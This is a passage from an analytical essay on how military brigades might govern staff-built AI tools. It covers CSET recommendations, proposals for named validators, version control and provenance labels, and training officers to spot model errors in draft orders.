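CSET recommends that commanders authorise a tool for particular times, places and purposes, and that units using such tools be certified regularly. It also recommends that units appoint a responsible AI officer to record flaws and mistakes, much as safety officers record accidents. These proposals would work well for a few important tools. But a brigade whose members have built 200 agents could not certify each one, and its responsible AI officer would probably be a captain with two other jobs. The brigade would have to start with the agents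 whose output goes into orders.

In their Modern War Institute article, the three captains from Fort Polk propose rules that a brigade could adopt without waiting for the Pentagon. They call for a named validator for each type of document, a version-control process, and a single source of truth that holds the current order and its supporting facts. They also want a written list of what AI may not draft without explicit human validation, including the commander's intent and the choice of main operation.

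These rules address different ways an error can spread. Suppose the engineer changes the safe river level from two metres to one and a half. With a single source of truth, everyone sees the new figure in one place. Version control shows that the logistics annex still uses the old one. The annex's named validator then has to correct it. If no one were named, each of three reviewers could assume that another had made the correction.

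The captains claim that a brigade without these rules would be better off not adopting AI, but they offer no comparison to support this. A staff that misuses version control today would still gain something from a tool that turns rough notes into a readable draft, though it might lose more from errors. The rules require little beyond the validator's time and would also catch mistakes that people make without AI.

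A label on each document showing how a language model was used would make validation easier. The Army War College article by Wilcox and Pfaff has a label disclosing that Gemini wrote the abstract through the Pentagon's own platform and that an author lightly edited it. A staff could add the model's version and the name of the person who checked the text. The label would have to stay with any sentence copied into another paper, and that rule would be hard to enforce.

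The captains also want staff colleges to teach the specific ways in which models fail. An instructor could give students a polished order that contains an invented checkpoint, the wrong battalion, two swapped phase lines and a movement time that is 40 minutes too short, then show them what they missed. The order should also contain a few surprising but correct statements, so that students do not learn to reject everything. Congress has ordered the CDAO to promote AI sandboxes, which are secure practice environments where people with little technical skill can experiment without affecting real systems. These sandboxes would suit this exercise, and instructors could repeat it with each new model to see which lessons are out of date.
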